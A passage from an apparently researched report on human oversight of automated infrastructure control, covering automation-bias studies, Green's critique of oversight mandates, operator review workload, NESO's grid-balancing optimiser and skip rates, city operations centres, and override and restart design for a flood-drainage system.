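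Some participants had to correct each figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer. They therefore missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and software left six, four, two or one of them available. People with a single available action decided faster and more accurately, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Accuracy and sense of responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in under 2% of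 decisions. The right action was always available in the first nine emergencies, and every action caused a crash in the last, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people catch bad advice. It does suggest that an operator whose only real option is "approve" will feel less responsible for the outcome.

Confidence is a poor guide to how well people are checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed faults with no visible sign, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

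Trained operators may do better than the participants in many of these experiments. Online workers who want to finish quickly have less reason to check than an operator whose town might flood. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had specialists doing tasks that fitted their work, and the other nine found much less bias under those conditions.

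Specialists can still lose skills. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After several hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain some of the fall.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

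Ben Green argues that governments should stop treating human oversight as their main protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. The policies assume that people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't.

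Green thinks that requiring a person to approve a tool's output can be worse than useless when that person has no realistic chance of catching its mistakes. The requirement makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt, so the agency has less reason to ask whether it should use the tool at all. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved its output.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants read files on people awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. Green also said that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as reported in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

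Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

### The conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) accept that the evidence is mixed, but point out that operators have caught automated errors in some settings and that researchers have learned what helps operators do so. They argue that a person can reduce risk only if four conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to the drainage operator.

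| Condition | What the operator needs | How the city could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to act | A control that keeps the gate shut or closes it again | The control needs the contractor's password |
| Access to the relevant facts | Measured levels, a camera at the gate and knowledge of the twin's weak points | The screen shows only the twin's forecast |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and carry out a decision | The operator spends a 12-hour night alone with a quiet screen |
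| Fitting intentions | The wish to prevent harm | The operator earns a bonus for keeping the twin running |

Under this scheme, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, but an operator who lacks any of them is not, even if the rota names them as the supervisor. The scheme is useful for finding weaknesses in a job, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that its creators did not validate it empirically. A city could meet all four conditions on paper and still have an operator who misses most errors.

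Good design can weaken Green's objection that people lack the ability to supervise algorithms, at least for some infrastructure. A drainage operator sees the water level change within minutes and can learn where the twin tends to go wrong, whereas a judge may wait years to learn whether a defendant reoffends and never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The information on the screen also matters. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which changing what people saw before or during a check significantly affected how well they detected errors. Neither fast feedback nor a better display helps when decisions arrive faster than a person can think.

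Improving the screen cannot resolve the objection about blame, because blame depends on contracts, discipline and how the city investigates accidents. The objection about legitimising bad tools also remains unless the city is prepared to act on unwelcome evidence. If the city tests the twin and its operators together, and would cancel the connection after a poor result, the operator's role does more than justify a purchase the city has already made. Control room design also cannot replace public review, which is a political decision.

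### How many recommendations one person can review

Suppose a cautious city council wants an operator to approve every change in pump speed, instead of letting the twin set the pumps within its operating envelope. Twenty-four stations with 12 updates an hour produce 288 recommendations. If the operator needs 20 seconds to compare each one with the water levels, the work takes:

288 × 20 seconds = 5,760 seconds = 96 minutes per hour

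Two people could just manage this workload if they did nothing else. An operator with 15 minutes an hour for the twin would have about three seconds for each recommendation, which is enough time to approve it but not to check it. The council would have a recorded approval for every command, but its operators would have reviewed almost nothing.

More staff would not solve the whole problem, because even careful reviewers reject some good recommendations. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and that the operator catches 60% of the wrong ones but rejects 2% of the good ones:

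- errors stopped: 10 × 0.60 = 6
- good actions blocked: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The review blocks 200 good actions for every 6 wrong ones, so about 97% of its rejections are mistakes. It reduces harm only if letting through a wrong action does more than 33 times as much damage as blocking a good one (200 ÷ 6 ≈ 33). That is unlikely for pump speeds, because the next update can correct them.

The result is very different for the overflow gate, where the city's acceptance threshold allows up to a quarter of the twin's proposals to be needless. If 25 of 100 proposals were needless, an equally skilled operator would stop 15 of them and also block one or two of the 75 good ones. Approval is therefore most useful where errors are fairly common and there are few enough decisions to examine properly.

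Asking the operator to be more suspicious would stop more errors but would also block more good actions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a theory that separates a person's ability to tell good cases from bad ones from their readiness to reject. The standard measure of that ability is:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

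Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. The drainage operator's d′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or 2.3. If the same operator became more suspicious and rejected 10% of good recommendations, the catch rate would rise to about 85%. The operator would then stop eight or nine of the 10 errors in 10,000 recommendations, but would also block about 1,000 good actions. To improve either the catch rate or the rate of rejecting good recommendations without worsening the other, the city has to raise d′ by giving the operator better evidence, more time or more practice.

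### What the screen should ask of the operator

Approval by exception saves the operator's time for doubtful cases. The twin sets most pump speeds by itself and needs the operator's approval only when a proposal is close to a limit or two sensors disagree. If it flags 5% of its recommendations, the operator gets about 14 an hour and can spend a minute on each.

Suppose those 500 flagged recommendations in 10,000 include eight of the ten errors, and the extra time raises the catch rate to 75%. The operator still stops six errors. Flagged cases are harder, so the operator might wrongly reject 10% of the good ones, but that blocks only 49 good actions instead of 200. Nobody reviews the other two errors, so the automatic limits have to contain any damage they cause.

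The benefit depends on how well the flags pick out the errors. If only two of the ten errors were among the flagged cases, the operator would stop one or two. A twin's overall accuracy doesn't measure this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. The city should also plan for storms. If bad weather tripled the number of flags, reviewing them would take the operator 43 minutes of every hour.

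The gate operator's screen should show a range for the predicted peak level and some alternative actions. "2.3 to 2.9 metres" is more informative than "2.6 metres", and the choices might be to open the gate now, wait for the next forecast or first speed up two pumps. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of answers with a stated probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately from such a set than from the full list. The alternatives have to be realistic, because adding two absurd options to a recommendation gives the operator no more choice than before. Reading them also uses some of the 12 minutes available.

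Operators should record their own view before they see the twin's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues explain that a person who has seen a system's answer tends to notice the evidence that fits it. The operator could look at the levels and the camera, then press "open", "keep shut" or "unsure" before the recommendation appears. If prompts came only when the twin recommended opening the gate, they would reveal its answer, so the city should sometimes send one when it doesn't. These extra prompts interrupt operators, and recording a view first may take too long when two emergencies coincide.

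Having operators give their own answer before they see the AI's advice is only a partial remedy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people from the US Military Academy and the general public did this. They still switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment could not test whether people missed problems that the AI failed to mention, which may be the greater danger in a control room.

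Rejecting a proposal should take no more effort than approving it. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that a form attached to the "reject" button will reduce rejections, and Sterz and colleagues warn that operators may avoid overriding a system if they must file a report each time. The operator can give a reason after the storm, and the city should ask for reasons for some approvals too, so that disagreeing with the twin does not mean extra paperwork.

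The number of alarms also needs a limit. If a cloudburst triggers three alarms at each of 24 stations, an operator who spends 20 seconds reading each one needs 24 minutes to read all 72. The software should group alarms with a common cause and put the most urgent group first. Grouping can hide an unrelated fault, so the operator must be able to open a group and see every alarm in it. Bainbridge also asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. A test alarm at the start of each shift is a simple way to check it.

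### Staffing, attention and practice

A second operator is expensive because covering one post day and night takes 168 hours a week. If each person provides 30 hours a week after leave and training, the post needs nearly six people, so the invented city keeps its second operator on call for storm warnings only. The city can also use this calculation to check a supplier's promise of savings, because a twin that needs an extra supervisor around the clock adds six salaries.

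People can watch a quiet screen attentively for only about half an hour, but an operator who takes over may need up to that long to understand the state of the system. If operators rotated every 30 minutes, nobody would have a full picture for long. It is better to keep the same person in charge and vary the work. Software can watch for rare events while the operator plans maintenance, talks to crews and inspects a few of the twin's decisions in depth. Shifts should overlap by half an hour, which adds an hour and a half of paid time a day with three shifts.

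Operators also need regular practice without the twin. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator where that isn't possible. In the invented city, an operator could run two stations by hand for an hour on a dry day. The pumps may use more electricity during that hour, and the city should count the extra electricity as part of the cost of automation.

A city may be tempted to cut this practice as the twin improves. Gan and Gan built an economic model in which a better automatic checker reduces the benefit of keeping people skilled, so the organisation invests less in their skills. In one illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker catches 86.8% and 75.0% respectively. These figures are modelled, not observed, but they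 show why the harm from cutting practice may go unnoticed until the twin stops.

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A city could copy this rule, as long as it counted only the hours when the operator made decisions without the twin's advice.

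Operators should practice on cases in which the twin is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults so that reviewers keep checking, while Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. A city can act on both by planting most errors in recorded storms on a training screen, where operators know that some proposals are false. If operators have agreed to such tests and a separate controller stops the false commands from reaching the pumps, the city could also plant a few unannounced errors on dry days to test ordinary attention, but it should not do so during a real storm.

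### Measuring whether supervision is real

An auditor can use a checklist to check whether operators have been trained and whether a stop button exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast such checklists with experiments that measure whether people detect bad outputs and intervene. Checklists are easy to use, but an auditor who relies on one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments produce better evidence, but they need specialists, and their results may not carry over from one control room to another. The city can use a checklist for equipment and procedures, and experiments to test supervision of the gate decision, where a failure would do serious harm.

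| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant errors of several kinds in recorded storms | Operators catch the obvious errors but miss the plausible ones |
| False rejections | Include sound proposals in the same test | Operators catch errors only by rejecting almost everything |
| Review time | Log the time from opening a proposal to deciding | The usual time is too short to read the water levels |
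| Changes of mind | Compare the operator's first view with the final decision | Operators nearly always give way, even when they were right |
| Unaided skill | Repeat the test with the twin's advice hidden | Scores fall from one year to the next |
| Backlog | Count the proposals waiting for review during storms | Proposals expire before anyone reads them |

A small test can give a misleading estimate of how often operators catch errors. If they catch 18 of 30 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. If they catch 60 of 100, the plausible range is 50% to 69%. Six operators could split 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, which would take each of them about 33 minutes at a minute per case. That would be enough to judge the team but not to rank its members.

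Tests with planted errors also tend to overstate how well operators detect errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research showing that this can happen, and notes that people tend to miss targets that seldom appear. Half the cases in the test are faulty, whereas in pump control only one recommendation in a thousand might be. The city should therefore treat the test result as an upper estimate and compare it with the real errors that engineers later find in the logs.

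The city should decide before the test what catch rate would justify relying on operators' approval for the gate. If it requires 60% and the operators catch 30%, it could first give them better evidence or more time and repeat the test. If the rate is still too low, the city should assess the gate as if the twin were opening it by itself. It should then either build limits that make this acceptable or remove the twin's proposals and have operators decide from the measured levels.

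## What electricity control rooms and city operations centres show

Since December 2023, engineers in Britain's electricity control room have approved batches of instructions that software prepares for batteries and small power stations. The control room belongs to the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the publicly owned company that balances the high-voltage grid. NESO calls the software an optimiser, but it works as a connected twin on the "approved action" rung. NESO publishes how often its control room skips a cheaper unit and uses a more expensive one, so outsiders can study at least some of its decisions.

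### Balancing the grid

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. The British grid's frequency rises above 50 hertz when there is too much power and falls below it when there is too little. Operators of generators and batteries tell NESO what they plan to do in each half hour and name prices for changing those plans. An offer is a price for producing more or consuming less, and a bid is a price for producing less or consuming more. NESO's control room accepts the offers and bids it needs through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. It also uses this market to keep flows within the power lines' limits, which engineers call constraints.

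Engineers could do this by hand when the market had only a few large power stations. Waqquas Bukhsh, a lecturer at the University of Strathclyde who wrote the optimiser, says in Utility Week's *Opening up balancing to batteries* that issuing an instruction took about 40 seconds per unit. At that speed, instructing 100 small units would take about 67 minutes. The number of units is still growing. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) puts the capacity of Britain's large batteries at 7.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with a target of 23 to 27 gigawatts for 2030.

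NESO's predecessor built the Open Balancing Platform, which is gradually replacing the older control room software. The platform went live on 12 December 2023, according to NESO's *Balancing programme*.

### How bulk dispatch works

NESO's *Optimisation Stakeholder Focus Group* (2025) sets out the process as it stood in June 2025:

1. Plan. Until about four hours ahead, engineers decide by hand which large units should be running and check that there is enough spare capacity.
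2. Set targets. Every five minutes, a separate program works out the cheapest way to meet forecast demand over the next four to five hours. It adds up the results by zone, a group of units that one engineer handles. Engineers can edit the targets.
3. State the requirement. The engineer for a zone asks for a certain amount of power, such as 300 megawatts over the next 39 minutes.
4. Choose units. The optimiser picks units using their prices and technical limits. The ordinary version has 60 seconds and looks up to an hour and a half ahead. A faster version, for correcting the frequency, has 10 seconds and looks half an hour ahead.
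5. Review. The engineer can approve the list, or remove some units and run the optimiser again.
6. Send. One command sends the instructions to every unit on the list, which can mean hundreds at once.

The program in step 2 also has to respect the network. For each group of units behind a constraint, it applies this rule:

power generated in the group − demand in the group ≤ limit

If the units in one region generate 900 megawatts and local demand is 300, the other 600 have to leave the region. An export limit of 500 megawatts would rule out this plan.

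The platform saves engineers a great deal of work. In one example in NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025), an engineer needed seven clicks for a task that would have taken 600 in the older software. NESO also estimates that bulk dispatch brings benefits of £66 million a year, though it is assessing its own project.

Engineers still have to steer the optimiser. NESO's June 2025 slides describe one engineer who needed five runs and some manual instructions to meet the target for the small-unit zone. The five solutions cost between 0.2% and 7% more than the theoretical minimum. In the first two runs, engineers declined the most expensive units by hand. Over a month of runs also reported in the slides, the ordinary version of the optimiser found the cheapest solution within its time limit in about 80% of cases for batteries, but only about half for small units.

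### Whether the optimiser removed the "human element"

Battery owners had long complained that engineers favoured large gas power stations over cheaper batteries. Bukhsh told Utility Week that the optimiser addressed this complaint: "We have taken out that human element." But he also said in the same article that engineers approve or change the optimiser's list and "just need to sense check that everything looks okay".

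That check did not prevent an early failure. Some battery owners had set their price at £10,000 per megawatt-hour, probably because they did not want to run, and the optimiser accepted several of these offers, though the volumes were small. The cause was a defect that could appear when a unit changed its output quickly around the boundary between two half-hour periods. The operator stopped using the platform for batteries until it had a fix on 8 January 2024. A reviewer should catch such an obviously wrong price, but the instructions still went out. Utility Week does not report whether any engineer noticed the prices before approving them.

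NESO's *Answers to your questions*, a running record of questions from the industry, reported in September 2024 that NESO had recruited more control room engineers, partly to reduce the number of batteries passed over. Some were still training in November, so NESO covered battery dispatch only at the busiest times. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Project updates* (2025) lists among the year's measures a dedicated battery dispatch engineer on duty around the clock.

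In October 2025 NESO also began letting engineers select many units from a list in price order, with the platform creating and sending the instructions in bulk. NESO introduced this option partly for units behind constraints, where it wanted to test its optimiser further before using it. Engineers can still instruct any unit individually.

The platform has therefore automated the typing and, in two zones, the first choice of units. People still set the requirement, remove units they distrust and choose units themselves where the optimiser isn't ready. They now approve whole batches rather than single units, so each approval has larger consequences and is harder to check in detail.

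The platform also made instructions to batteries smaller. NESO's *Skip rates* reports that between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the energy dispatched from batteries rose by 425%, while the number of instructions rose by 1,347%. The average instruction was therefore only a little over a third of its earlier size. This fits a complaint that Ben Guest, a battery fund manager, made to Utility Week in early 2024 about "loads and loads of trades" that were "absolutely tiny".

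An independent review of the control room, carried out in 2025, made 33 recommendations, including a human factors audit and an additional national balancing engineer. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), which summarises the review, warns that the job will soon be too complex for people to handle without computer help. It therefore proposes preparing the control room for more AI tools. The review treats staffing and automation as complements, which is consistent with what NESO has done since 2023.

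### What counts as a skip

A skip happens when the control room accepts a more expensive unit even though a cheaper one is available. The skip rate is the amount of cheaper energy passed over, divided by all the energy accepted for balancing. NESO calculates it for every five-minute period, separately for bids and offers.

NESO's forum slides give an example. Suppose the control room needs 5 megawatt-hours and has 11 units that can each supply one, numbered from cheapest to dearest. The cheapest choice is units 1 to 5, but the control room accepts units 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. It has skipped units 3 and 4, so the skip rate is:

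2 ÷ 5 = 40%

Now suppose that unit 4 was already holding back some output so that it could react if the frequency changed, and that the control room had accepted unit 9 to prepare it for the same service. Neither was a free choice between prices. If NESO leaves both out, the control room needed only 4 megawatt-hours and skipped only unit 3:

1 ÷ 4 = 25%

Both calculations use the same engineers' decisions but different definitions. NESO applies its exclusions in stages. In one set of its figures, the skip rate is 64% with no exclusions, 40% at stage 5, which is the usual headline measure, and 37% at stage 6, which also excludes the frequency service in the example. The headline measure covers only about 22% of the energy the control room accepts. Most of the rest involves constraints or units that engineers can't call on at short notice.

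Older figures differed even more. Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023) reports that a trade body for storage companies put the skip rate for large batteries at 80% between November 2022 and May 2023. During the same period, the operator told the industry that only 0.3% to 0.4% of its actions were out of price order without a recorded reason. Both figures could be correct, because the trade body counted all skips and the operator counted only those it had not explained. A public body that reports overrides should therefore publish both the total and the number it considers unexplained.

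### How the skip rate has changed

NESO has comparable data only from December 2024, a year after the platform's launch, because it didn't keep some of the necessary records before then. Nobody can use this measure to compare the control room before and after the optimiser arrived.

| Period | Skip rate, bids and offers combined |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% |
| July 2025 | about 41% |
| December 2025 | 32% |
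| Average for 2025 | 39% |
| Average for January to June 2026 | 31% |
| June 2026 | 35% |
| July 2026 | 39% |

The January, December and annual figures for 2025 come from Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026), and the others from NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). NESO credits the fall during 2025 to both the platform and new tools that show engineers their skips, so the figures don't isolate the optimiser's effect.

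The later rise may be partly seasonal, since the rate in July 2026 was still 2.4 percentage points lower than a year earlier. But total skipped energy grew from 205 to 241 gigawatt-hours because the control room was doing much more balancing. To explain the summer increase, NESO says engineers may have committed slower power stations early and kept batteries in reserve, then needed less from the batteries than expected.

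Skip rates have improved less for batteries than for other technologies. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the skip rate fell from about 38% to 26% for large gas power stations and from 37% to 17% for biomass. It stayed at about 44% for batteries, even though engineers had bulk dispatch for them throughout. This suggests that automating the choice of units would not by itself stop batteries from being skipped.

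NESO also corrected and republished its own data after finding a software bug in November 2025. The bug had left some slow-starting power stations in the calculation, which made NESO look worse than it was. The revised skip rates for bids were one to four percentage points lower in every month from January to September, with January's falling from 53% to 49%. Anyone who relies on a measure of oversight should test the software that calculates it as carefully as the twin.

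Other records from the control room are in dispute. The grid exceeded its constraint limits five times during a heatwave on 23 June 2026, according to leaked papers described in *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits* (Jones, 2026). NESO published its skip rate for that month but withheld the frequency and voltage figures until an outside investigation and a review by Ofgem, the energy regulator, were complete. EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* reports that an independent review found no instruction to suppress records. A later report found serious failings in governance and culture that undermined transparency, according to *Governance and culture failings at UK power grid operator* (Prickett, 2026). On 4 December, Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026) reported that NESO's chief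 executive had resigned, with regulatory investigations still under way. An operator can publish a detailed measure of costs while there are serious doubts about how openly it reports on safety.

### What skips cost

NESO estimates that energy skips cost nearly £35 million in 2025, or about £2.9 million a month. This was 3.5% of what it spent on energy balancing in the market. It used the stage 6 data to compare the cost of the units it accepted with the cost of the cheapest units available in each five-minute period.

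This is probably an overestimate. The calculation assumes that engineers knew exactly what was coming, and it treats each period separately, as if a battery that discharged now would still be full later. According to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document*, limiting each battery to one full charge and discharge a day would cut the estimate by about 25%. The consultancy LCP Delta checked the analysis for January to September 2025 and agreed that the result was probably too high.

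The estimate also leaves out actions that the control room took to manage constraints. NESO's report for July 2026 gives the volume of skipped energy but no newer cost, so the £2.9 million should not be used as a figure for 2026. The estimate is also hard to compare with NESO's claim that the price list and better displays bring £46 million a year in benefits. That is more than the entire estimated cost of energy skips in 2025, so most of the benefit would probably have to come from elsewhere, such as managing constraints.

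### Which departures were justified

NESO tested 38 possible explanations for skips by looking for statistical relationships with the skip rate. By January 2026 it had found strong relationships for the frequency service and the division of units into zones, and moderate ones for reserve, wind forecasts and features of the platform. Errors in demand forecasts had only a weak relationship. These are mostly correlations, so they don't prove what caused any particular skip.

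| Reason for passing over the cheaper unit | Whether it justifies the skip |
|---|---|
| It is already holding back output for the frequency service | Yes. NESO removes these cases at stage 6, but they remain in the headline rate |
| It can't change its output fast enough, or has to run for longer than the control room needs | Yes, if its owner has declared its limits accurately |
| A unit with a higher price costs less overall | Yes. In one of the five runs, the optimiser itself chose an expensive unit because it could start and stop quickly |
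| It is a battery behind a constraint | Sometimes, if using it would raise the cost of managing the constraint as a whole |
| An engineer is saving a battery for later | Sometimes. It depends on how likely the later need was, and NESO counts it as a skip |
| It belongs to another zone | Not on physical grounds, because zones exist to divide up the work |
| An engineer prefers a familiar power station | No, but NESO had not finished testing how much individual discretion matters |

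The clearest case of an engineer improving on the apparently cheapest choice involves a battery behind a constraint. Suppose strong winds in Scotland produce more power than the lines to England can carry. The owner of a battery in Scotland plans to export, so the control room pays the owner not to. The battery still has its energy, so the owner can plan to export again in the next half hour, and NESO has to pay again. An engineer who expects this may instead choose a wind farm with a less attractive price. This may lower the total bill, but it still counts as a skip. In October and November 2026, NESO consulted on how to handle these batteries. One option was to limit how often engineers use each battery during a constraint, which would replace personal judgement with a rule.

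NESO tentatively estimates that the skip rate would be at least 21% even with perfect dispatch, because some skips are unavoidable. The 2025 average was 39%, so NESO could have avoided at most 18 percentage points, or just under half of all skips. The estimate is only a rough guide because NESO used a simplified analysis with limited data.

A skip is also different from an override. The optimiser causes some skips itself, such as when it runs out of time before finding the cheapest solution. An engineer who overrides it by removing an expensive unit from the list may reduce the number of skips. The measure also does not show when an engineer approves a bad proposal, if that proposal uses the cheapest units. For example, a battery that has declared more energy than it holds would look like a good choice in the data until it failed to deliver.

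In *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026), NESO's director of system operations set a target for the skip rate to average 30% from January to June 2026. The control room missed it by one percentage point. Engineers can watch the rate at their desks almost in real time. NESO acknowledges that a lower rate doesn't guarantee a lower cost. An engineer who keeps a battery in reserve before a difficult evening raises the rate, even if the decision is sensible.

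### City operations centres

A city operations centre brings many services into one room, and its software usually has less authority than NESO's optimiser. The figures cities quote are also harder to check, because many come from the city itself or its technology supplier.

Rio de Janeiro opened its operations centre in December 2010, after floods and landslides that April had killed dozens of people in the city. IBM supplied much of the technology. Staff from about 30 public bodies and service companies watch cameras, rain gauges and weather radar, and send out crews, close roads or warn residents. The software mainly gathers information and forecasts the weather, which puts the centre on the monitoring and recommendation rungs. The sirens in hillside neighbourhoods come closest to automatic action. The city has set rainfall thresholds for sounding them, but staff give the order.

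The widely repeated claim that Rio's operations centre cut emergency response times by 30% came from its promoters. Christopher Gaffney and Cerianne Robertson were more critical in *Smarter than Smart* (2016), arguing that Rio's smart-city projects did little about the city's deep inequalities. Their criticism concerns whom the centre serves, not whether its staff recognise a wrong forecast or act on a correct one in time.

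Hangzhou, in eastern China, gives its software more authority. The city and the technology company Alibaba launched City Brain in 2016. The system estimates traffic from cameras and other data, and it can change the timing of connected signals without a person approving each change. It can also turn signals green along an ambulance's route. When it detects a possible accident, it alerts the police, who decide how to respond.

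Alibaba reported that traffic in a pilot district moved about 15% faster and that ambulances arrived in half the time. Supporters also point out that Hangzhou fell from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities by AutoNavi, a mapping company that Alibaba owns. The city was also extending its metro and limiting new car registrations during those years, so comparing traffic before and after City Brain can't show how much the signals contributed. A better test would switch the automatic timing on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare the journeys. That would measure the software, but to judge the people supervising it, the city would also need to record when police officers changed a signal plan and what happened next.

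India has built city operations centres on a much larger scale. Its Smart Cities Mission, which began in 2015, included an integrated command and control centre for each of 100 cities, and the national government reports that all 100 are operating. The centres typically combine street cameras with data on traffic, refuse collection, street lighting or water. Many became emergency coordination rooms during the Covid-19 pandemic. Staff mostly watch screens and direct other people, although some cities have traffic signals that adjust automatically.

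The national total shows that the government built the centres, but one centre may control signals while another only displays camera images. The housing ministry's framework for assessing each centre's maturity relies largely on cities assessing themselves. An auditor would have to visit a centre, list the commands its software can send and compare the operators' logs with what happened on the street. Findings from one city would not necessarily apply to the other 99.

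### Comparing the cases

| | NESO | Rio de Janeiro | Hangzhou | Indian centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | Software proposes a batch and an engineer approves it, or the engineer chooses from a price list | Staff decide | Software changes some signals; police respond to accidents | Staff decide most things; some signals adjust automatically |
| Speed | 10 or 60 seconds to prepare a batch | Minutes to hours | Within minutes for signals | Differs between cities and services |
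| Visibility of overrides | Partial: skips are public, but their origin is not | Few automatic decisions to override | The traffic figures do not cover overrides | The national total does not cover overrides |
| Public reporting | Daily data and monthly reports | Public warnings, and claims by promoters | Mainly claims by Alibaba and the city | A national total and self-assessments |
| Measured effect | Skip rate fell from 43% to 32% during 2025, then rose to 39% in July 2026 | 30% faster emergency response, according to promoters | 15% faster traffic in a pilot district, according to Alibaba | No single measure covers all 100 centres |

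Even NESO's data can't show whether its engineers improve on the optimiser. In November 2023 someone from the industry asked whether the operator would publish which instructions came from the optimiser and which from engineers. The operator replied that the systems held confidential data and were part of critical national infrastructure, and promised only to consult internally. The published skip data list the units that were cheap enough to use and the reasons for excluding others, but not who or what made each choice.

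To measure oversight, NESO would have to record each list the optimiser proposed, what the engineer added or removed and why, and how long the review took. Analysts could then estimate the cost and security of the proposed and final lists, using only the information available at the time. Publishing the results after a delay of several months, without naming individual units, might address much of the concern about security. The city centres' figures on traffic speeds and response times are even less suited to this comparison. Evidence on how well people catch a model's mistakes still comes mainly from experiments.

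## Override rights and manual fallback, worked through on Rotterdam's storm surge barrier

NESO's engineers can remove a battery they distrust from the optimiser's list, and if bulk dispatch fails, they can still instruct units one at a time. This manual fallback keeps the grid running. Without one, an operator who overrides a twin must choose between a bad automatic service and no service. This is especially serious at the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam, where a computer closes the gates without human approval. An operator who only stopped the computer would leave the city exposed to flooding.

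### Choices in designing an override

Designers first have to decide how much an override stops. Suppose the invented city's drainage twin sets one of its 24 pumping stations to a clearly wrong speed. If the operator can only switch off the whole twin, correcting that setting means losing 23 good ones, and the operator may hesitate. If the operator can only cancel a single command, the twin may send it again five minutes later. The city therefore needs one control that cancels a command, another that keeps a station or gate under manual control until somebody releases it, and a third that disconnects the twin from all equipment.

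Operators also need a way to start actions the twin has not proposed. If the forecast misses a cloudburst, the operator may have to open the overflow gate, which a stop button cannot do.

Who may use each control should depend on the harm a mistaken override could do. An operator can return a pump to its fixed water-level rules alone, because a mistake costs little. Blocking the float switch that opens the gate in an emergency is more serious, because a mistake could put sewage in the streets. The city could require a second person to agree, but that person may not answer in time. If each of two people answers before the deadline in 95% of cases, and independently of the other, both will answer in:

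0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90% of cases

The rule would raise the share of cases in which nobody can act from 5% to about 10%. The city should use it only for overrides where delay does less harm than a mistake. For other overrides, one person can act immediately while the software alerts a colleague who can reverse the action.

Engineers should time an override from the operator's decision to the movement of the equipment. The on-screen button may respond instantly, but if the twin checks for a stop command only at each update, the pumps could follow the old settings for another five minutes.

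The override should work without the twin's software, network, login or power supply. A button on the twin's screen, for example, stops working if the screen freezes. Engineers can test this by shutting the twin down completely and trying every override. They should also check that the operator can still read the water levels with it off.

Operators need protection as well. People notice the damage from a mistaken override more readily than the flood a correct one prevented, so an operator who worries about discipline may decide that doing nothing is safer. The city can put in writing that it will judge an override by what the operator could see at the time and won't punish an honest mistake. The rule should also cover an operator who left the twin running in good faith. Otherwise, staff may switch it off at every doubt to protect themselves. The rule should not cover deliberate harm or disregard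 of a known danger.

The city has already decided that the operator may restart the twin if the cause of the stop is known, and that otherwise the decision belongs to the head of drainage. It also needs a safe restart procedure. Suppose the operator disconnects the twin at 2:10 a.m. while a command to open the gate is waiting, then reconnects it at 2:40, after the rain has passed. If the twin carries out the old command, it will release sewage for no reason. Before a restart, the software should delete all waiting commands and read the actual state of every pump and gate. The twin should then run for several updates without sending commands, so that the operator can compare its proposals with the water levels. The operator can then hand back one function at a time. Each pump should start from its current speed rather than jump to a new one, which control engineers call bumpless transfer.

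### Safe states

A safe state is one in which equipment can remain without doing harm while people find out what is wrong. If one exists, designers can make the override put the equipment into that state, so the operator doesn't need to diagnose the fault before pressing the button.

| Equipment | What happens if automatic control stops | Whether that is safe | What has to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
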